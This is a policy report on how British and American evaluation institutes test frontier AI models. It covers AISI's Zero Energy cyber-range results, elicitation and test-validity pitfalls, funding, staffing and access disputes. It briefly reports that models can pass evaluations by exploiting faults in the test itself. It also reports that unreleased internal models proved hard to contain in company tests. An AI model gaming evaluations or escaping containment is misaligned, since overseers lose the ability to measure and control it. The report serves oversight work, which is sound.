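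About 20 organisations received GPT-5.6 at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public release followed on 9 July. A source told Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI also called the limited release voluntary, though not its preferred approach.

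This arrangement gave CAISI time to test the model before the public could use it, but Transformer describes CAISI's role in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6 as peripheral. The government has not said which test results would have made it request a longer delay, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days of limited access were based on an accurate assessment or on negotiation.

### "Almost all of our classified systems"

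Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a banking committee hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release.

An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies, working with Anthropic, had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but cautioned that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). This is a much weaker claim than Warner's, that the model broke into almost every system. The NSA declined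 to comment, so it has confirmed neither account.

Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later warned readers not to take the quote literally. Joshi thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out those caveats. Security practitioners made a similar point in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Some of the doubt arises because nobody has said how many systems the agencies tested, whether anyone was defending them, or whether the testers started from inside the network. The last detail matters a great deal because the government keeps classified networks separate from the public internet.

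The claim became stronger as it moved away from the people who ran the test. Rudd told Warner, Warner told the Senate, The Economist quoted Warner, and social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach". There is no public record of what Rudd said, so it is unclear whether Rudd or Warner dropped the conditions. The briefings that IFP calls sanitised lose alarming details on their way to policymakers, but this one apparently lost reassuring details. Passing a finding through several people can produce an overestimate as easily as an underestimate, depending on what each of them thinks is worth repeating.

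Mythos could still be dangerous despite these doubts. AISI had found that it could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had access, and many old government systems may be weakly defended inside. Epoch AI's evidence of a large advance in writing exploits also makes it plausible that the NSA's testers got further than the unnamed official's description suggests. Warner's claim remains unverified, and the agency that could verify it has good reason not to publish the vulnerabilities in its own networks.

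## Evaluation institutes in Britain and the United States

In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked two Anthropic models after about a day of advice from the NSA. It apparently made little use of results from CAISI, its office for testing such models. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, are evaluation institutes, which are government bodies whose own staff test AI models, before release if possible.

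An evaluation institute can reduce a government's distance from the research frontier. Its staff know how to test models, have access to models that the public cannot use, and can report on a model before its release instead of months later. Official judgments will improve only if the tests measure the right capabilities and the results reach the people who make decisions.

### One test from start to finish

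AISI has no regulatory powers, so it can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. For example, OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI switched off the model's hacking safeguards so that the testers would not mistake a refusal for inability.

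The testers also need a realistic task. AISI first adapted public "capture the flag" exercises, in which a hacker looks for a piece of text hidden in a deliberately flawed system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software. The testers give the model a goal, such as finding protected data, and leave it to work through many steps alone.

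Elicitation then involves trying different scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and keeps it working through a long task. Testers also repeat each test, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models on two ranges a total of 122 times, about nine times per model on each range. Somebody then has to read the records of the runs to learn how a model succeeded or why it failed.

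AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released it on 17 November, and published its findings on 1 December. The NCSC responded the same day by warning that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation, so it had presumably seen the findings beforehand. Anyone who relied on the public report learned of the findings two weeks after the model's release.

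### The Zero Energy result

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for attackers in its earlier ranges. It left none in Zero Energy, so a model would have to find a way through that the designers had not intended.

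AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. An unrelated technical fault cut short one run of GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
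| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

Headlines focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The same model's median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with AISI's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares attacking a network with building one, and no human team attacked Zero Energy for comparison.

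Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate on this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher. AISI was also impressed that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

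AISI mainly confirmed what OpenAI had already concluded. On 17 November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. AISI found that both models could do this. Without such a test, British officials would have had to accept OpenAI's rating on trust or dismiss it as advertising.

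The result also surprised AISI. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. Its surprise and these revisions count against the view that distance alone explains why governments underestimate AI, because few government bodies are closer to the frontier than AISI. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra let AISI correct its view of that model, but when it began to build Zero Energy, it had to guess what the next models would do. De Zoete gave no date or probability, so the size of the error is unknown.

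AISI has been testing frontier models since November 2023. Two years later it published its first public analysis of trends in these models, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers areas that matter for national security and public safety. The report found that companies' safeguards seemed to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Better safeguards benefit the public, but they also make pre-release access more useful to assessors, because officials can learn less about a model's abilities by trying the public version.

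AISI's tests since then suggest that models' hacking ability has risen quickly. Claude Mythos finished The Last Ones, one of AISI's full attack simulations, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete such a simulation, so the advance was not confined to Anthropic. By December two models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, though AISI admits that it cannot quantify how much harder it is.

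### When a score is too low

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the Astra models' successes. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

Testers can easily miss a real ability if they give a model only a few attempts. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of getting through a network each time it tries. There is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten independent attempts will all fail, and the testers may then conclude that the model cannot do it. An attacker who can make 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, unless somebody notices the failed attempts and intervenes.

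Time limits have a similar effect. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or longer. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded them as failures and judged the model much less capable.

The same problem arises when a company grants access shortly before a release. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median length would take nearly eight days if done one after another. AISI tested the model for four days, so it must have run several attempts at once. It would have had little time to study a failure, improve the scaffolding and start again. More money for computing would not have helped much, because twelve runs at the median price cost only about $2,000, and skilled staff and time with the model are scarcer than money.

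### When a score is too high

A model can also do better in a test than it would in reality. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI therefore did not learn whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage in a working company.

AISI also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. In its next version, AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network. Until then, the result is better evidence that the models can take over a network from within than that they can break in from the internet.

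Other differences from a real company could raise or lower the score. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to exploit, including human ones.

Besides brute force, a model may pass by finding a published solution or exploiting a fault in the test itself. AISI switched off internet access for Zero Energy, which removes one way of cheating. Ruling out the others requires reading the records of the runs, and the 23 successful runs lasted about 650 hours in total. Reading the records can raise a score as well as lower it since, as IFP points out, models sometimes fail only because the question was flawed.

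AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks the models can probably do more than it saw. That is a reasonable judgment about the models' abilities, but the result is not the least an attacker could do to a real company, because the company may have defences and the public version has safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the British government's announcement of the Trends Report, also warned that the findings came from controlled tests, not real use. An official who passes on only the headline could overestimate the immediate danger even if AISI has underestimated the model.

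### What each institute has to work with

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Britain's followed the first international summit on AI safety. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it a new mandate, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. The administration renamed the institute again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

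Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or act on a finding. AISI is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Congress has not written CAISI's duties into law. The AI Action Plan lists many of them but only recommends that agencies carry them out.

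The two institutes differ most in funding. CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The second funding ratio leaves out the loan, so both imply that AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

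IFP's estimate of up to $84 million a year for all of CAISI's tasks breaks down as follows.

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Following AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with companies and allies | $10.2 million |
| Computing, contractors, support staff and overheads | about $32 million |
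| Total | $84 million |

IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP also priced a smaller version at $26 million, which could run the core tests for weapons, hacking and backdoors but would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies or other countries. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 would roughly cover this version.

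IFP checked its estimates against the staffing of bodies like AISI, so its $84 million figure is unsurprisingly close to AISI's budget. The figure is a fair guide to what a CAISI on the British scale would cost, but it does not show that a body of that size would prevent the next surprise. AISI has such a budget, and a model still beat its hardest range the first time the range was used.

CAISI has good access for its size. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated earlier ones to fit its new mandate. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where CAISI can use secret information about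 weapons or government networks that companies would never see.

Officials from other agencies may take part in these evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Involving them is a sensible way to reduce delay, since an official who helped with a test does not have to wait for the report.

AISI is better connected to the people who use its work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute works with the NCSC to design its ranges and respond to the results. AISI published its findings on Zero Energy under its own name and included the caveats, whereas the NSA's findings on Mythos became public through a senator's second-hand account.

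AISI's work is also more visible in the companies' documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. This is weak evidence that AISI's larger staff finds more, because the companies decide what to list and CAISI may report its most serious findings in secret.

### Who gets to test first

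Another problem for AISI is that the companies it depends on are mostly American. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, and Kelly counts the September release as the second such case within a month.

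A senior American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, also describes the request as a demand for an American review first, not a permanent ban. AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before that model launched in June. The official's account fits this only if American agencies had also gone first then, or if the policy allowed exceptions.

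The White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding flaws may find them in American government networks, and it is safer if fewer people have the model before they are fixed. The argument is weaker for models that are already on sale, although AISI would have received versions with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get.

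Even a short wait could greatly affect AISI's results. If American agencies use up the days between a model's completion and its release, AISI can test only the public version, with its safeguards on, and will tend to underestimate the model's capabilities. The companies were free to refuse the request, but refusal was probably unattractive because the government had restricted a model from each of them in June.

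The administration later reversed the restriction, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A month later AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. If the September request had still been in force, AISI might have had to wait until after the American review to publish anything about the model, or test the model with its hacking ability partly blocked. Britain has the larger institute, but a decision in Washington can still suddenly increase its distance from the frontier.

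### CAISI's independence

The June ban on publishing CAISI's assessments was evidently incomplete, since results for two Chinese models came out in July, but in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped. In Britain, by contrast, AISI's publications in May and June included a study of whether people will be able to oversee future AI systems, a test of whether chatbots admit to being AI, and some of the software it uses for evaluations.

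CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed one director in April, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said that there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had six months earlier invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI.

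Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House or the AI industry could now influence CAISI's findings, or at least what it discloses. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

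An office that reports directly to Cairncross would be harder to overlook than CAISI was in June. But the White House wants to keep the American lead in AI, avoid slowing AI companies down and, at times, punish one of them. An evaluator who depends on the White House may find it easier to report that a Chinese model is weak than that an American one is dangerous. Nobody has produced evidence that CAISI has changed a finding for this reason.

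Publication would make such a change easier to detect. For example, outsiders can compare the two institutes' hacking results for GLM-5.2, and the match is good evidence that neither institute distorted its findings. They cannot do the same for American models if only AISI publishes. CAISI could withhold details that need to stay secret, such as how to build a weapon, and still publish a model's scores, how many attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on. American car regulators publish crash test results even when a manufacturer would rather they did not.

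In late June the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million for CAISI. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also asked for more money and support for the institute.

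A legal mandate would make it harder for a president to close CAISI or leave it short of staff. Transformer expects that CAISI would otherwise do much the same work under the smaller bill, with more stability and slightly more money. The bill would not require the White House to read CAISI's results before deciding whether to block a model.

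## Hiring and borrowing staff from AI companies

AISI and CAISI need people who can get the best performance out of a model, and most people with that skill work for the companies that build the models. Hiring or borrowing them can make up for a lack of expertise in government, but some will own shares in a company they assess, or hope to work for one later.

### What written reports leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He reported in 1974 that none had managed it from published descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

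Elicitation is probably similar. Someone who has spent a year building scaffolding can often tell whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because a tool broke. They can also judge a company's claims. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the jailbreak of Fable gave attackers nothing new, officials needed someone who knew which other models to test and how thoroughly to test them. CAISI had such people, but officials apparently made little use of their work, so hiring experts was not enough.

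People who leave an AI company usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, so they cannot tell a ministry that hires them what their old employer is about to release.

### Federal pay and company pay

The main American federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025. A higher scale reached $250,600, but it covers few posts, and most of those need Senate confirmation. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000, including shares, based on what employees report to a website. At that rate, an engineer who spends two years at the top of the main federal scale gives up about $610,000. The best researchers would give up far more, since Meta has reportedly offered packages worth as much as $1.5 billion.

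Bonuses hardly help, because total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. An agency can add 25 per cent to a salary, or 50 per cent with permission from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but under that limit somebody already at the top of the main scale can gain at most $55,400. OPM can lift the limit for posts it considers critical, and IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers and team leaders under special authorities for scientists.

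AISI has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, much of it as an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay.

OPM has also let agencies skip most of the usual hiring steps for technical AI staff through 2028. This speeds up hiring but doesn't attract more applicants. Government technology work has an image problem as well as a pay problem. In 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one.

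### Ways in

Staff from AI companies can resign and take permanent government posts, but several other routes are temporary, and some let people keep their company jobs.

| American route | Can AI company staff use it? | Length | Who pays | Company job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | Yes | No limit | Agency | Resigns |
| US Tech Force | Yes | 1 to 2 years | Agency | Leaves for the term |
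| Special government employee | Yes | Up to 130 days a year | Agency, or unpaid | Keeps it |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | Up to 2 years, renewable for 2 more | Employer, agency or both | Keeps it |
| Pentagon talent exchange | Yes | 3 months to 2 years, renewable | Company | Keeps it |
| Detachment 201 | Yes | About 120 hours a year | Army | Keeps it |

US government agencies usually arrange secondments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations, but not companies. CAISI could use it to borrow a professor, or perhaps someone from a non-profit that tests models, but not an engineer from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. IFP regards such secondments as a stopgap that could not staff even a small version of CAISI.

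The Pentagon has its own exchange program for company staff, which the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend to AI jobs across the government. The company keeps paying the employee, but the law bars the employee from access to information that would be commercially valuable to the company and from making decisions reserved for government officials. A borrowed engineer could therefore help run a test but not sign the official assessment.

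OPM announced the US Tech Force in December 2025 as a programme of 1,000 fellows, managed by people from the private sector. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. That suggests many technologists would accept government pay, but expressing interest requires no commitment, and there is no count of how many came from frontier developers. The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' salaries, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave OPM 60 days to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the programme, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

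Special government employees work part-time and may hold another job. David Sacks advised the White House on AI under this arrangement for more than a year by spreading out the 130 days he was allowed to work. The America First Policy Institute wants a Tech Force Reserve on the same terms, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon.

Detachment 201 is a small Army Reserve unit for technology executives. In June 2025 the Army commissioned its first four members as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. They can tell the Army what companies can do, but they serve only 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, which is too little time to run a serious evaluation.

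Governments can also take on fellows paid by outside organizations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, has placed AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices. Politico reported in 2023 that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so this kind of funding still raises the question of industry influence.

Whether staff need security clearance depends more on the post than on whether they are hired or borrowed. The United States gives clearances only to citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies. Britain's AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, and some of its posts need no vetting. But ordinary British security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher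 who has just moved from San Francisco to London could therefore start testing models long before being cleared to read secret intelligence about who might misuse them.

### Collin Burns

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he became CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026, 13 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. He left the post that Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes The Washington Post, whose sources said the White House had forced him out and that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting, the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

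The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The accounts are compatible on the dates, since most new employees are still completing paperwork in their first week, but they differ on who made the decision.

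Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If officials were instead worried about a conflict of interest, the usual remedy was to recuse Burns from decisions about Anthropic, but in April 2026 that would have kept CAISI's director away from Mythos. Either way, CAISI lost a leader with recent knowledge of two frontier developers just as the government was trying to understand one of their models. Researchers considering a federal job now have to weigh the risk of a quick dismissal as well as the lower pay.

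### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the institute that became CAISI. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that matter to national security.

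By then he had been away from OpenAI for three years. His experience testing models at a non-profit was more recent and probably more relevant.

In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee, while remaining a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The foundation says he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal has to cover every company's models because a low score for an Anthropic or Google model might benefit OpenAI. This deals with the obvious conflict, but it also means CAISI can no longer use him for the work it hired him to do.

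Former company staff do not always defend the industry, as Christiano (2026) shows. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He also asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which evaluation institutes exist to assess.

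### Jade Leung

Leung worked on governance and policy at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She then helped set up AISI and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, also made her his AI adviser. She divided her time between the two jobs and, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, reported directly to Starmer and the science secretary.

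Leung's double role gave AISI someone who could explain test results in Downing Street without passing them through several departments. AISI already had plenty of people who could test a model, so this was a different problem from the one Burns could have solved. CAISI had nobody in a position like Leung's when the government blocked Fable.

The arrangement depended heavily on her. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She remains AISI's vice-chair, advises the government's AI taskforce on security and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Three weeks later Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, was still looking for an AI adviser, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). The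 new adviser would also work on graduate jobs and public services, which may leave less time for frontier AI.

### Shares and future jobs

An official finding about a model can delay its release or put off customers, so an evaluator who owns shares in the developer has a reason to judge the model leniently. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption. An evaluator with neither must sell the shares or stay out of the evaluation.

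Selling shares can be expensive and slow, especially if the company is private and lets staff sell only at certain times. The America First Policy Institute lists divestment among the reasons AI experts avoid government. Officials who have to sell can defer the tax on their gains, unless they are special government employees. A company may also be able to pressure former staff who keep their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its leaving agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

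Divestment does not remove an official's interest in a future job at an AI company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had been secretary of the Army when it commissioned an OpenAI executive into Detachment 201. Nothing suggests that the commission led to the job, but officials who notice such moves may think about their own prospects. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for at least a year, but that ban does not stop them from taking a job at a company.

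Studies in other fields disagree about whether the prospect of a private job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be worse. In 2015, Ed deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. They found that lawyers who went on to private firms had generally been tougher in court, apparently because winning hard cases advertised their skill. They also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

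AI evaluators have incentives both to impress AI companies and to avoid harming their business. Finding a way round a model's safeguards improves an evaluator's job prospects, since companies list AISI's discoveries in their own documents and want to hire people who can make them. Judging a model too dangerous to release is more like refusing a patent, because it costs the company money and doesn't impress anyone there. An evaluator who wants a company job might therefore report individual flaws eagerly but hesitate to judge the model too dangerous to release.

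There is less research on officials who come from industry. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing home inspectors in 1992 and found weak evidence, at best, that a past job in management made inspectors more sympathetic to the industry. AI evaluators, though, have more room for judgment than inspectors, who can see for themselves whether a home is clean.

The best evidence for recruiting from several companies comes from medicine. In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed the votes of nearly 1,400 members of committees that advise the American government on new drugs. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker were more likely to vote for it, while members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias. These ties were current, so the result may not hold for people who left a company years ago and sold their shares.

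Recruiting widely also makes recusal practical. Suppose an institute has 12 evaluators and nobody tests a former employer's models. If all 12 came from one company, the institute could not test that company's models. With four from each of three companies, it would have eight evaluators available to test the models of any one of them. AISI's leaders have a somewhat similar mixture of backgrounds. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University, and its first interim director came from GCHQ.

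### Sharing the industry's assumptions

People from different companies may share the same views because they read the same papers and many have worked together. Recruiting from all of these companies would therefore not correct a mistake that the whole industry makes. The Manhattan Project veterans at the CIA had a similar weakness when they used the timetable of the American bomb project to judge the Soviet one.

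Former company staff may overstate AI capabilities in government assessments, which is just as plausible as the usual fear among critics that they will play down danger. Engineers who have watched models improve from inside a company may expect the trend to continue, and those who leave for a government safety institute are probably more worried than colleagues who stay. Christiano's estimates fit this pattern, though they may also be right. During 2025 and 2026, when the public and many experts expected too little of AI, hiring people who shared the industry's optimism would probably have made official forecasts more accurate. Hiring such people would have made forecasts less accurate in the early 1980s, when American AI researchers took Japan's plans at face value.

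None of the studies of lawyers, patents, inspectors or drugs measured this kind of error. An institute could measure it with little extra work by asking every evaluator to predict a model's score in writing before testing it, then comparing the errors of former company staff with those of colleagues from universities and intelligence agencies. Managers could then correct for any consistent difference.

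### Knowledge that goes out of date

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years. An engineer who joined the government for a two-year Tech Force term would finish it with a badly outdated picture of what companies have in development. Leung had been away from OpenAI for about three years when she left Downing Street, and Christiano had been away for five when he joined its board.

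Some of what these staff know goes out of date faster than the rest. A rough idea of what the best model can do may be wrong within months, but the habit of checking for a broken tool before recording that a model failed should stay useful for years. Knowledge of companies' methods falls somewhere in between. For instance, the switch to reasoning models in late 2024 meant testers had to learn how much time to give a model to think.

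Shorter terms would keep knowledge more current, but more of the staff would be thinking about their next job. Part-time service creates a stronger conflict of interest. A member of the proposed Tech Force Reserve could have used an unreleased model at work the day before serving, but would still be on the payroll of the company that built it. The Pentagon exchange limits the harm by restricting what participants may see and decide, but those restrictions also make them less useful as assessors.

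Permanent staff can also keep up by testing new models as they appear. Someone who does this every few weeks has less need for recent experience at an AI company, as long as the companies keep sharing their models.

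## Reporting laws and voluntary access to models

Government evaluators can keep up with AI only while companies let them test new models, and in the United States companies do so by choice. Lawmakers in several places have tried to require some of this sharing. Their rules work much better for models that a company sells than for internal models, which a company uses or tests but has not released.

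### Internal models

More than two dozen people told Axios in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, which had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

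OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company denied in its reply that the internal models were stronger. The sources were anonymous, and employees who worry about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist, but the companies' own publications support part of the story.

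*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, charts the company's progress. The charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had released none of them. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on an index of overall capability.

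Companies keep new models to themselves for varying lengths of time. Anthropic's staff had Mythos six weeks before selected partners did, and OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it. Anthropic's August model was three to four months old when Kaplan published his charts, though the date given for it may mark the end of a stage of training rather than the first day of use. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, a model three and a half months ahead can complete tasks about one and a half times as long. An official who judges the frontier by public models will therefore underestimate it, and the error grows when progress speeds up.

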